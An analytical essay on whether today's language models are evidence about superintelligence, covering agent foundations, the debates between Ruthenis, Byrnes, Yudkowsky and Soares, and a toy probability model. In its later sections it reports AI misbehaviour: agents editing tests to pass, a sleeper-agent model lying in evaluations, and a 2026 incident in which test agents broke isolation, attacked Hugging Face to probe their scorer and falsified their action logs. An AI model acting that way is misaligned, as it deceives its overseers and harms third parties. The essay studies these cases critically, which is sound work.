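# Whether Current AI Systems Tell Us What Superintelligence Will Be Like

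## What the dispute is about

AI safety researchers disagree about how much they can learn about superintelligence by studying today's AI systems. A superintelligence would be an AI system, or a group of systems, far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work, and nobody has built one. The current systems, as of 2026, are large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and the agents that developers build on top of them. Some researchers run experiments on these systems and expect the findings to hold, at least roughly, for far more capable successors. Others expect a superintelligence to work so differently that most of the findings will not apply to it. One small field, agent foundations, developed without such experiments. Its researchers seek a general, mostly mathematical account of what agents are and how they reason, make choices and keep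 their goals, and they hope it will apply to almost any sufficiently capable agent.

Definitions of superintelligence differ in how capable a system must be. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase, "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, require more. Their system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The more capable the system must be, the further researchers must extrapolate from 2026 models. Genewein and colleagues describe two ways to study superintelligence. Researchers can approach it from below, by extending the trends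 in today's systems, at the risk of finding that superintelligence is very different, or from above, by studying a mathematical limit on intelligence that no computer can run.

### Agent foundations and its idealised agents

The field of agent foundations got its name from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. In December 2014, MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* announced the agenda by Soares and Fallenstein. MIRI added the words "Agent Foundations" to the agenda's title in 2016 to distinguish it from a newer one.

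One question is how an agent can reason about a world that contains it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the difficulty with two characters. Alexei plays a video game that turns his button presses into pictures on a screen. He can hold every possible version of the game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in it. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store an accurate model of it, and her own decision is part of what she has to model.

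Theorists understand Alexei well. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It considers every computable environment and gives each program q that generates one a starting weight of 2^−ℓ(q), where ℓ(q) is the program's length, so simpler environments count for more. It discards the environments that conflict with its observations and picks the action with the highest expected reward over the rest. But AIXI is uncomputable, so none of the environments it considers can contain an AIXI. According to Genewein and colleagues, work from 2025 extended the theory to agents that can reason about worlds containing such agents, though there is still no practical algorithm.

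Self-knowledge can do damage even in a trivial choice. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that may take $5 or $10 and cares only about money. It knows its own source code, and before acting it searches for proofs about what each action would bring. If it finds a proof that the $5 brings more, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the 5 it gets 5, and if it takes the 10 it gets 0". Suppose P had a proof. The agent would find it and take the $5, and P would then be true: the first half plainly, and the second because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of P would make P true, and the agent can prove that much. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that a system which can prove "if P has a proof, then P" can also prove P itself:

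□(□P → P) → □P

where □ means "has a proof". Given enough time to search, then, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. More thinking doesn't help it.

The other question is whether goals survive self-modification. Soares and Fallenstein hold that agents have, by default, a reason to preserve their preferences, since an agent will usually get less of what it wants if its successor wants something else. But preserving them is difficult, because an agent can't vet a smarter successor by working out what it would do in every situation. If the agent could do that, the successor wouldn't be smarter. The agent has to trust the successor on general grounds. The natural argument is that the successor reasons as the agent does, and the agent's reasoning is sound, so the successor's is too. For agents that rely on formal proof, this argument leads to inconsistency, again because of Löb's theorem.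 *Tiling agents*, a reference page on the web forum LessWrong, calls this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. Agents that trust their future selves for no reason avoid the inconsistency but can put a task off forever, always confident of doing it later. Demski and Garrabrant report that the positive results so far cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good enough outcome rather than the best one.

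By 2026 the question had a much messier counterpart in working software. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites another agent and its own procedure for making improvements. The experimenters added tasks with self-signed security certificates to the benchmark that guided the rewriting. In response, the improving agent wrote a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited it and kept producing insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark. But they inherited a written instruction, not a goal in the sense of the 2014 theory. It is far from obvious that the two pose the same problem, and people who think they do will find such experiments much more informative about superintelligence.

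Soares and Fallenstein had a practical reason for starting with idealised agents. In 2014 nobody had a working design for a smarter-than-human system, so most of the work of making one safe could not begin. They thought work could begin on problems that "almost any sufficiently advanced AI system" would face, whether it arrived in ten years or a hundred. They wanted to understand both what problem a system is meant to solve and why that particular system should be expected to solve it. Only the second has to wait until the system exists.

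Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon did for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step a machine takes follows necessarily from the last, while no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible continuations and works back from the end. No computer can search the full tree, but anyone who understands Shannon's ideal player can see what practical chess programs approximate, which Poe could not.

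They allowed that people might reach superintelligence without the theory, using heuristics nobody understands, but doubted that such a system could be made to serve human interests. Demski and Garrabrant, who compare their work to science rather than engineering, note that evolution produced human brains by brute force, with no understanding of any of these puzzles. They worry that developers will use the wrong concepts to think about the powerful systems they build, but they don't predict that a real AI will fail because it is bad at the $5 problem.

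### How developers make a current system

Developers start with a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and pretrain it on an enormous body of text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable (formally, it minimises the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave that token). The resulting model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. People or other models compare answers to the same request, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Developers then use reinforcement learning on tasks. For example, the model attempts a programming problem many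 times, and training strengthens whatever led to code that passed the tests. Finally, developers add ordinary software around the model, often called scaffolding, which gives it tools such as a web browser and a memory that lasts from one session to the next.

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. In a language model, each pass produces one token, which the software adds to the input for the next pass. A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts, and it can take thousands of forward passes. Each pass can perform only a fixed number of computing steps in sequence, so longer reasoning mostly has to go through the written text. Researchers can read that text directly, which is much easier than working out what happens inside a forward pass.

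No one has to write down what an agent is or what it wants at any point in this process, which is a large part of why the agents of the 2014 agenda seem so different by comparison. Genewein and colleagues do see a possible connection. They suggest that pretraining on internet-scale text resembles a resource-limited version of the universal predictor inside AIXI, and that planning and search on top of it could supply the rest of the agent. They call the arguments for this incomplete and concede that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

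### Three questions that people run together

"Can we learn about superintelligence from current systems?" sounds like one question, but people who argue about it are often answering different ones.

One question is whether an observation of a current system makes some claim about superintelligence more or less likely. An observation E is evidence about a hypothesis H when P(E | H) differs from P(E | not H). Suppose a model misleads its evaluators in a test. If models of this sort would do that whether or not superintelligences will deceive people, the result is not evidence about superintelligence, though it may still be a reason for alarm about the model.

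Another question is whether superintelligence would turn out differently if companies had built today's systems differently. Today's systems can influence later ones through code, training data, engineers' habits, and the text that current models write and later models train on.

Researchers also disagree about method, specifically whether to build a theory of agency by observing current systems. The answer depends partly on matters unrelated to what superintelligence is like, such as how soon anyone needs the theory and whether work on proofs about idealised agents is making progress. A researcher could accept that current systems are evidence about superintelligence and still think that studying them is a poor use of a career.

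Current AI systems could influence superintelligence without being good evidence of what it will be like. Suppose a company uses a language model to write the software for a different kind of AI, one that learns in simulated physical worlds and never trains on human text, and this new AI becomes superintelligent. The language model influenced the outcome, since another model would have written different software. But a test of how the language model handles dangerous requests is poor evidence about the new AI, because the two share no data, training or architecture. A theorist might still want to study the language model, because it is a working agent whose inner workings researchers can examine. If a proposed definition of "goal" gives nonsensical results when they apply it to the model, the definition is probably bad.

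One AI system can just as easily be evidence about another without influencing it. If two laboratories secretly train models by the same method, each can learn something about the other's model by testing its own.

One argument for studying current systems rests on path dependence, which means that the outcome of a process depends on its early steps even after a long time. The argument is that what people build now shapes what they build next, so superintelligence will inherit features from current systems. This makes current systems useful evidence only if the inherited features are ones that researchers can recognise and care about. The simulated-world AI might inherit nothing but a coding style.

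### How the argument developed

The dispute over method is older than language models. In the LessWrong comments on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, one reader doubted that anyone could work out a useful theory of safety before the capability existed, and said that in their experience even a primitive prototype helps enormously. A co-author agreed that a prototype would be valuable, but replied that none existed and that waiting for one seemed imprudent. When another reader listed candidates, including the cognitive architectures CogPrime and ACT-R, the co-author thought they were so far from general intelligence that safety work on them was unlikely to matter later. The co-author also expected that a solution would take more than "deeper neural networks". Developments since then give each side some support. Years of experiments on CogPrime would probably have taught researchers little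 about GPT-6 Astra, as the co-author's view implied. But current systems are very deep neural networks, and they have advanced a long way without a theory of safety like the one the agenda sought.

MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced a second agenda alongside the institute's work on idealised agents. This agenda covered the alignment of advanced machine-learning systems and was to take about half of the research team's time.

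Once capable language models gave researchers something to experiment on, the argument shifted towards evidence. Some people took the models' behaviour as a reason for optimism about more powerful AI. Thane Ruthenis replied on LessWrong in 2023 that these models provide almost no data relevant to aligning it. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair (2023) was unsure what role experiments had in the field. By 2025 and 2026 this had become a debate over whether people who want a general theory of agency have to test it on language models or can develop it through definitions and proofs.

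## The case that current systems tell us little

Thane Ruthenis's *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023) bluntly states the sceptical position. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do whatever human minds can do, and alignment is the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. Ruthenis was answering researchers who had studied language models closely and had come to think the older fears about AGI were too gloomy. He agreed with much of what they had found, but argued that it concerned whatever the current way of training neural networks produces, whereas the fears concerned artificial agents that model the world and plan in it as humans do, but with inhuman processing power and inhuman values. He thinks that because people call both of these "AI", they assume without realising it that the two overlap.

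Ruthenis compares current systems with older programs. He argues that nobody would study the bots that players fought in shooting games around 2000, or the small networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits in the 2010s, and claim to have learned what algorithms run inside a language model. The bots support his point better than the digit readers do, because programmers wrote the bots' rules by hand. A digit reader is a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters in much the same way as a language model's. He later granted that findings about training can carry over.

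### One cause for the safety and the limits

The argument starts from humans, the only generally intelligent agents observed so far. Humans can steer the world towards what they want, and cleverer people are usually better at doing so and at deceiving whoever tries to stop them. Human values are complicated and can drift far from instinct once people start to philosophise. People whose values differ only slightly have often been bitter enemies, as the history of heresies shows. Nothing suggests that humans are as capable as a mind can be. A more capable system with somewhat different values could outwit humanity and would have a reason to. Ruthenis fears such a system, and he defines it partly by its likeness to humans in how it plans and models the world.

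On the evidence of 2023, language models didn't fit the definition. The optimists Ruthenis was answering often said that a language model contains no "homunculus", an inner schemer working out how to gain power, and that training would never produce one. Ruthenis accepts this. Both sides also accept that if language models are an early form of AGI, then AGI need not scheme. The optimists believe that language models are an early form of AGI, so they conclude that AGI need not scheme. Ruthenis thinks anything as general as a human must be able to scheme, so he concludes that language models are not an early form of AGI. Both sides expect language models to be harmless, so their harmlessness doesn't settle which side is right.

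He then claims that language models are harmless and limited for the same reason. He thinks that scheming against developers and founding a new field of science both require a system to search privately for actions that will bring about some distant outcome. So he predicted that a language model a thousand times larger still wouldn't try to take over the world, but wouldn't do anything revolutionary either. He did worry that people would misuse such models, for example for mass surveillance. Later models have made his forecast harder to defend. But AI companies are trying to build AGI, so he argues that they will look for whatever is holding the models back and remove it, which will also remove what makes them harmless.

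In his scenario, a researcher correctly works out why the systems of the day are safe, then goes back to improving them. Later they find a small change that removes a limitation in the architecture. The safety argument depended on that limitation, but nobody rechecks the argument because the new system still looks like a language model with a minor tweak. It does well in tests, they scale it up, and training produces an AGI that schemes. They have no tools for detecting a schemer because they had convinced themselves that there couldn't be one.

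Even someone who rejects the rest of the argument can take a useful habit from this scenario, writing down what each safety argument depends on and rechecking it after every change. The claim about a common cause is shakier. Ruthenis asserts it more than he argues for it, and he bases his picture of what general intelligence must involve on a single example, humans. His reassurance about language models also depended on developers keeping "the current training setup", but they have since changed it by training models heavily with reinforcement learning on tasks and having them reason at length in text. These changes could be the tweak he feared or more of the same, and his post gives no way to tell which, other than finding a model that schemes.

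### The replies and the narrower claim

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected in the comments that AIs no smarter than humans could have transformative effects. He imagined AIs that had human abilities, were well aligned and cheap, and ran at a hundred times human speed. Within a year, they could do far more alignment research than people have done so far. He added that real systems won't match the human profile exactly, and that even human-level ones may well be misaligned. But if AIs of roughly this kind do much of the work on superintelligence, the systems that researchers need to understand first are closer to current ones than Ruthenis's argument suggests.

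Greenblatt also objected that a language model might do very little planning within a single forward pass and still be a powerful agent, because it can plan in its chain of thought. Ruthenis replied that a system able to automate all research but unable to reason about consequences made no sense to him. Greenblatt agreed, and said he had meant an agent that reasons about consequences perfectly well, but only in words. If it didn't hide messages in the text, people could read its plans, and most stories about secret scheming would not apply. He gave about a 15% chance that AI will be able to automate research and development while its forward passes remain this weak. Another commenter agreed that this would be very good news for controlling AI, but said developers were not on course to make the written reasoning a reliable guide to the real reasoning.

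Ruthenis conceded that such agents were conceivable, but he expected them to need so much computing power that a change of architecture would produce AGI first. He called this a hunch, based partly on the repeated failures of AutoGPT, an early program that ran a language model in a loop and let it set its own next steps. The hunch looks weaker now than it did in 2023, because chains of thought have become an ordinary part of how models work.

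Ruthenis's argument also depends on what counts as a language model. He told one commenter that a complicated enough set-up would no longer be "just an LLM" (large language model). The commenter replied that in the set-ups they had in mind, programmers write all the extra software as ordinary code, and everything opaque still happens inside language models. If an AGI does its reasoning with language models, then knowing how to align language models is relevant to aligning the AGI. Ruthenis can therefore defend the claim that language models will never be AGI by calling any successful system something else, but he can then no longer defend the claim in his title.

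Greenblatt attacked the title too. If Ruthenis had argued only that ordinary chatbots' lack of catastrophic behaviour is weak evidence about more powerful systems, Greenblatt would have found the claim unoriginal, though not overstated. But researchers can also build "model organisms", models that they deliberately train to have a dangerous property so that they can study it, and Greenblatt expected careful experiments on these to produce significant data about AGI. Ruthenis admitted that he might have been too drawn to a provocative title, and he accepted that current systems give some data on how training pressures shape a network. He still held that the algorithms current models run in their forward passes may lack something essential to an AGI's thinking, so assuming that an AGI will share their limitations is a bold and poorly supported step.

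That claim is much easier to defend, and it leaves a good deal of room for experiments. One commenter estimated that language models favour the view that AI could greatly speed up science without dangerous goal-seeking, by odds of about 1.5 or 2 to 1. Someone who started at 50% would then move to 60% or 67%. The commenter imagined people who feared an alien invasion, and whose scientists captured an animal from the aliens' planet. It was as clever as a chimpanzee, and they got it to summarise novels on request without harming anyone. The commenter thought this would be a little reassuring. Ruthenis thought it would be no more reassuring than a puppy that a tribe had adopted from a technologically advanced neighbour, since the puppy's loyalty is no evidence about whether the neighbour plans to take the tribe's land. The commenter replied that language models, unlike puppies, can do intellectual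 work, that they remain steerable, and that people should keep updating as the systems come closer to AGI.

### Byrnes and the brain-like paradigm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brain algorithms might inform AI, discounts language models for a different reason. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he predicts that they will never become superintelligent, however much developers add to them, and that another paradigm will, meaning a family of AI methods with a common architecture, training procedure and source of data. He guesses that over 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance instead see language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence.

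Byrnes calls the alternative brain-like AGI. His later post *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) describes it as more or less an "actor-critic model-based" reinforcement-learning agent. Such an agent learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to predict the results of its actions. One part, the actor, chooses what to do, and another, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow. According to Byrnes, language models get almost all their power from imitating human text, which makes them impressive quickly but leaves it unclear how they would get far beyond what people already know. He compares brain-like AGI with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Brain-like AGI has to reach human understanding from nothing, and an agent that can do that can probably keep improving.

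Byrnes's main evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human brain. He describes the cortex, the brain's outer sheet, as something close to one learning algorithm in about 100 million repeating units. The instructions for building a brain have to fit into a fairly small genome, and evolution changed little between the ancestors we share with chimpanzees and us. Yet humans invented farming, science and rockets with this one design, without modification. A person can also learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control with a few hours of practice. Byrnes infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", that language models lack it, and that developers are compensating with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering. His test for whether an AI has this core is whether it can write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without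 human help.

Byrnes thinks this core could still be undiscovered, even though finding it would be worth so much. He concedes that breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but wheeled suitcases could have appeared long before they did, and the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, is still unsolved after years with a $1 million prize on it. Researchers have dozens of theories about the layers of the cortex, but none has led to a simulation that does what a cortex does. He takes this to show that something important about learning remains undiscovered.

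He guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch and run it at human speed, with training taking a thousandth of the computation that went into language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, so his estimate is roughly 2 × 10^22. He expects superintelligence to take another 0 to 30 person-years of research once the new paradigm does anything that looks impressive and relevant to AGI, compared with millions in the scenario *AI 2027*. He allows zero to two years between the time when the paradigm still seems irrelevant and the arrival of superintelligence. He says all this is "probably 5 to 25 years" away.

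The short interval matters most because it limits what researchers can learn in advance. If Byrnes is right, one training run could take the new paradigm from obscurity to superintelligence, and its developers might never release a weaker version. Researchers would then have years of experience with language models but almost none with anything resembling the system they have to control. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that without a conceptual breakthrough, that system would scheme and would not care whether people live or die. He still sees a use for experiments, but thinks researchers should study brains, which are available now.

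Byrnes says he won't argue in the post for his belief that language models will fall short, and he doesn't defend the computing estimate there either. The brain shows that some physical system can learn this way, but not that people will find the algorithm before language models reach superintelligence by another route, or that it will run efficiently on a computer chip once they find it.

A comment under the post disputes the short interval. The commenter thinks language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, yet they took many years of research. The commenter expects inefficient versions of a new paradigm to come before the efficient one, and expects people to run them on huge clusters of chips and combine them with language models and imitation of humans to get results sooner. A system would then automate large parts of AI research more than a year before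 anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The commenter estimates that even AlphaZero's method needs 30 to 300 times more computation to go from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play. Byrnes replies to such arguments that something specific would have to hold the new paradigm at a middling level even after hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't see what it would be. The commenter suggests it would be inefficiency, since early versions might need a thousand times more computation than a human lifetime of learning, and closing that gap would take a while. If so, researchers might be able to study brain-like AI for a year or more before it becomes superintelligent, perhaps in a form that is partly a language model.

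*Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* returns to Byrnes's views after the interviewer used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and was surprised that it had become so capable while staying friendly. Byrnes still expected the next generation of AI to be qualitatively different. His position is consistent, because Claude's friendliness is poor evidence about an AI that works differently. But Claude Code's capability counts somewhat against his separate prediction that language models will stall.

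### The first test that nobody can afford to fail

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2014 agenda, make an argument that doesn't depend on a new paradigm. On the page *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?* in the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they leave open whether any real obstacles remain. They say small adjustments to current techniques might be enough, or researchers might need another insight as important as the ones behind earlier advances.

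*A Closer Look at Before and After* bases its case against trusting lessons from weaker systems on the consequences of failure. It says developers must align an AI "Before it is powerful enough and capable enough to kill you", and that this "alignment must then carry over to different conditions", those of After, when a superintelligence could kill everyone if it preferred to. The methods have to work After, even though developers can test them only Before. Yudkowsky had made the point more briefly in *AGI Ruin*, writing that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal".

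Suppose, they say, that you are thinking of making your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country, and you first make him the pretend dictator of your town to see whether he abuses his power. He behaves well. But the townspeople are watching, and they could still beat him up and refuse him the job. He also never had the option of ordering the army to intimidate parliament. If Bob would behave well in the town whether or not he would abuse real power, his good behaviour there is almost no evidence about what he would do as dictator.

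Yudkowsky and Soares object to making the test more realistic by convincing an AI that it really could take over. They argue that an AI foolish enough to believe this is a different AI from one that sees through it. Being told that you have a weapon is also different from having built one and understanding it in detail. Researchers might instead try to read the AI's internal states and predict what it would do with a real opportunity, but they would be relying on a theory of how minds change as they become much more capable, and nobody can test that theory in the relevant conditions beforehand. Using several superintelligences to police one another has the same flaw, since that arrangement also has to work the first time.

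They compare this to the history of physics. Newton's mechanics made superb predictions across a wide range of cases, but it would fail for a payload sent to a distant planet at close to the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. The book also makes a comparison with space probes, which Steven Adler illustrates in his review with the Mars Polar Lander. The lander cost more than a hundred million dollars and seems to have crashed because its builders, who could only approximate a Martian landing in their tests, hadn't perfectly anticipated the conditions it would meet. But Newton's mechanics remained an excellent guide to everything that moved slowly. The comparison with physics shows that a successful theory can fail outside the range where people have tested it. It doesn't show that any particular finding about AI will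 fail, or how far the tested range extends.

The argument also applies less to bad behaviour than to good behaviour. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) holds that many alignment problems don't naturally appear in systems too weak to be dangerous, but it also cites experiments on current models, including Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" study from January 2024. In MIRI's telling, the researchers gave a model secret instructions in training, and the model kept them secret during evaluations and calculated, incompetently, when to lie to improve its chances of release. I don't think this is a contradiction, because tests on weak systems can catch a model that schemes clumsily, even though a model that can't yet scheme will pass them. If bad motives tend to show up in clumsy forms first, a long period without such signs would be mildly reassuring after all.

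How much reassurance current systems offer depends partly on how gradually AI becomes dangerous. In the LessWrong comments on *The Problem*, someone asked whether three years of work with nearly human-level AIs, before any were obviously superintelligent, would change the conclusion. One reply said that it would make the analysis far more complicated, and that an AI takeover would then look about a third as likely. Yudkowsky and Soares can respond that even those three years would not include a single test of an AI that could win. A critic can accept this and still think the step from those AIs to one that could win is small enough for many methods to keep working. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* takes a similar position, granting that a takeover is plausible but rejecting Yudkowsky's confidence, which it puts at more than 98%.

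### What each argument assumes

If superintelligence turns out to be a much larger language model, trained roughly as developers train them in 2026, Byrnes's argument would not apply, because it depends on a new paradigm. Ruthenis would have been wrong that such models can't become general, but he could still say that some late change to the training had made them unsafe without anyone noticing. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would still apply, because it depends only on AI becoming able to overpower humanity.

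Suppose that clumsy versions of a brain-like paradigm are around for five years before capable ones arrive. Most of what researchers had learned from language models might be useless, as Byrnes expects, but they would have better systems to experiment on, and his worry about having no time to test would be much weaker. The problem of Before and After would remain. It would disappear only if no AI or group of AIs ever gained a real opportunity to take over, or if researchers had a theory good enough to predict what an AI would do with that opportunity.

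The arguments therefore have different implications for someone who wants better evidence. If Ruthenis is right, they should check, at each change of architecture or training, whether the old reasons for thinking the system safe still hold. If Byrnes is right, they should study brains, and early brain-like AI if anyone builds it. Yudkowsky and Soares can't recommend a better system to study, because they think decisive evidence would come only from a superintelligence that was free to act, and they want governments to stop anyone from building one.

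## The case that current systems are evidence, and how findings have carried over

Ruthenis and his critics both argue by analogy, he from humans to AGI and they from language models to AGI. In the comments on *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, one of the people behind shard theory (an account of how learning systems come to have values) proposed that an analogy counts as evidence only if the same causal mechanism produces the trait in both systems.

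The commenter's example was an analogue computer that simulates a spring. A weight on a spring obeys m·x″ = −k·x, where x is how far the weight has moved from rest, m is its mass and k is the stiffness of the spring. The charge Q in a simple electrical circuit obeys an equation of the same form, L·Q″ = −Q/C, where L is the circuit's inductance and C is its capacitance. An engineer can therefore learn from the circuit how the weight will bounce, even though nothing in the circuit stretches.

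### Humans and language models under the test

Ruthenis infers from humans that general intelligence comes with the ability to plot. A commenter pointed out that humans also tend not to destroy the world and tend to care about each other, which could support a very different conclusion. Anyone who prefers one conclusion needs a reason to think that whatever produces the trait behind it in humans will also operate in an AGI.

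There is a fairly good reason to expect that what we know about plotting in humans extends to AI. Deceiving people may just be ordinary planning that takes their beliefs into account. If so, an AI that plans well enough to run a research programme can also deceive, and it shares this mechanism with humans in the loose sense that a circuit and a spring share an equation. Kindness is harder to extend to AI, because human kindness probably owes a lot to evolution in small groups and a childhood among other people, and AI systems have had neither. They do learn concepts such as fairness from an enormous amount of human writing before later training shapes their motives, but nobody knows whether that is an adequate substitute.

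So the test supports Ruthenis's claims about what an AGI could do more than his claims about what it would want. The commenter asked him how anyone knows that a future AI will have internal goals that link up across situations, so that it keeps pursuing the same things over time. The commenter expected dangerous agents eventually and gave a 5–15% chance of a huge catastrophe, but thought the agency would come from the software around a model, not from secret plotting inside a forward pass. The two dangers need different precautions, because developers can log and read what passes through ordinary software but need much better tools to find a plot inside a network.

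Ruthenis replied that nobody had worked out how any general intelligence functions, so neither side could show that its mechanism was right. He thought each side had an analogy that might be wrong and an ambitious theory that wasn't rigorous. Shard theory assumes that brains and AI systems both start as roughly random networks and learn from prediction and reward by small adjustments. It concludes that both end up with many habits that particular situations trigger. Ruthenis accepted that this was true of humans and would be true of AGIs, but thought it left out whatever makes a mind general.

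Some traits of language models are more likely than others to carry over to superintelligence. Reward hacking means scoring well in a way the developers didn't intend, for example by editing the tests that a program has to pass. It happens because training strengthens whatever scores well, and automatic checks can't cover everything. Any system that learns from reward under imperfect checks can reward hack, including the brain-like AGI that Byrnes expects. Readable reasoning has causes more specific to current models, which reason in text because each forward pass allows only a limited number of steps and because they learned to reason from human writing. A new architecture could remove the first cause, and a new source of data could remove the second. A chatbot's friendly manner comes from imitating people and from training on people's preferences, so there is no obvious reason to expect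 it in an AI that learned without human text.

The test is too strict if it requires people to know the mechanism. Sailors used the moon to predict tides long before anyone could explain the connection. But a sailor who knew the pattern in one harbour could be wrong by hours in another, and without an explanation he couldn't tell in advance which harbours would differ. AI researchers are in a similar position with most of their findings.

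### How far one finding should move a forecast

A toy calculation shows how much depends on whether a trait carries over. Its numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

Suppose that with probability q a trait transfers, meaning that a superintelligence will have it if today's systems do and will lack it if they don't. With probability 1 − q there is no connection, and today's systems show the trait with probability b whatever the superintelligence will be like. If the superintelligence will have the trait, the chance of seeing it today is q + (1 − q)b. If it won't, the chance is only (1 − q)b. Seeing the trait multiplies the odds that the superintelligence will have it by the ratio of these two chances:

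(q + (1 − q)b) / ((1 − q)b) = 1 + q / ((1 − q)b)

Someone who starts at 50% and takes b to be 0.5 should move to 55% if q is 0.1, 75% if q is 0.5, and 95% if q is 0.9. The table also covers a trait that today's systems would rarely show by coincidence (b = 0.05) and the case where researchers look for a trait and don't find it.

| Chance of transfer (q) | Trait seen, b = 0.5 | Trait absent, b = 0.5 | Trait seen, b = 0.05 | Trait absent, b = 0.05 |
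|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 45% | 76% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 95% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 5% | 99% | 9% |

In these terms, Ruthenis's "nearly no data" means that q is tiny. With b at 0.5, a finding changes the odds by less than a tenth only if q is below about 5%. The commenter who thought that language models shift the odds by 1.5 or 2 to 1 was in effect using a q between 20% and 33%. This is a modest disagreement about a number nobody knows, but it looks much larger when people frame it as whether current systems are relevant at all.

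The columns for the rare trait help explain why bad news from weak systems can count for more than good news. If today's systems would hardly ever scheme by coincidence and q is 0.5, catching one scheming raises the forecast from 50% to 95%, while finding none lowers it only to 33%. Even 33% is too low if today's systems are too weak to scheme.

A test result is also weaker evidence about what a superintelligence will be inclined to do if researchers instructed the model to misbehave. Most capable models might have done the same just because they follow instructions, which makes b high. The result still shows what the model is able to do.

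The wording of the trait matters too. "Edits the test files in a programming task" is narrow, and someone might give it a q of 0.2 and a b of 0.05. "Finds ways to score well that its developers didn't intend" is broad, and might get 0.8 for both. With those figures, either observation multiplies the odds by 6. But someone who already gave the broad trait a 90% chance would only move to 98%, while someone who gave the narrow one 10% would move to 40%. The broad finding is safer to project onto a superintelligence, but less useful to a developer who wants to know what to guard against.

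### Cheating the scorer, from one agent to hundreds

Reward hacking should carry over well, given its cause, and so far it has. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, describes the typical publicly known case from about six months earlier, in which a single agent edited test cases to make them pass or opened an answer file it wasn't supposed to see.

A much larger incident happened at OpenAI in July 2026. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Cotra was one of the three investigators. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of cybersecurity skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. An estimated 30–40% of the programs in the test were impossible to break into in the way the instructions required, which the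 designers hadn't intended. Many agents, usually ones with an impossible task, looked for a way to cheat and found a way to leave each other messages. About 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, so they didn't need Hugging Face for those. But they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had got the answers. As far as METR could tell, they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR believes the check they feared did not exist.

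This broadly repeats the earlier finding, since agents that couldn't succeed honestly looked for another way to get a passing score, but almost everything else about it was new. The agents divided up the work, and one of them handed out hundreds of assignments. They researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records METR examined contained falsified entries, all small and apparently experimental. Cotra writes that she began the investigation with a "fundamentally incorrect conception" of what had happened, supposing that a few agents had separately got loose and gone to steal answer keys. An investigator who knew about the earlier cases could have predicted cheating on impossible tasks, but those cases didn't lead Cotra to expect an organised group of hundreds.

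The agents' willingness to make sacrifices would have been especially hard to predict from the earlier cases. Some agents volunteered for experiments that risked failing their own task, so that the others could learn something. Developers train models on tasks that last days at most, so one might guess that the models would learn to pursue immediate rewards instead. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain the sacrifices, but METR didn't investigate that possibility. About 95% of the agents in the attack came from an unreleased research model that METR calls "highly-persistent", and OpenAI withheld some details of how it had trained and used this model. The rest were copies of a public model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These shares don't show that the research model was more inclined to join in, because they also depend on how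 many copies of each model had the chance.

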